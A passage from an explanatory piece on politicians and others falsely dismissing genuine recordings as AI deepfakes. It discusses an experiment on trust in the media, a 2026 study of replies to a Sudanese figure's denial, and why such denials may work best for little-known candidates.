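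Falsely calling a real story fake did not reduce general trust in the media in this experiment, so the immediate damage may be to accountability more than to trust. Rival campaigns could make this lie more believable, though. A campaign that publishes a fabricated video of its opponent gives that opponent an excuse to dismiss a genuine one later. The same confusion can hurt ordinary people and news outlets, such as Corbeau News, which Russian accounts falsely called fake in the Central African Republic.

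Claiming that a recording is AI-generated doesn't always convince people. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies to a tweet in which Ardol, a Sudanese public figure, made this claim about a damaging recording. Most commenters rejected it. Many pointed to the recording's inside jokes and local slang, which they thought AI could not yet imitate. Others said they already knew what Ardol was like.

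People who comment on a tweet aren't a representative sample, and AI has become better at slang. But the Sudanese commenters could compare the recording with what they knew of the speaker, while Grohmann and colleagues chose American politicians partly because their German participants were unlikely to know them. False denials may therefore work best for politicians that voters barely know, such as candidates in local races.
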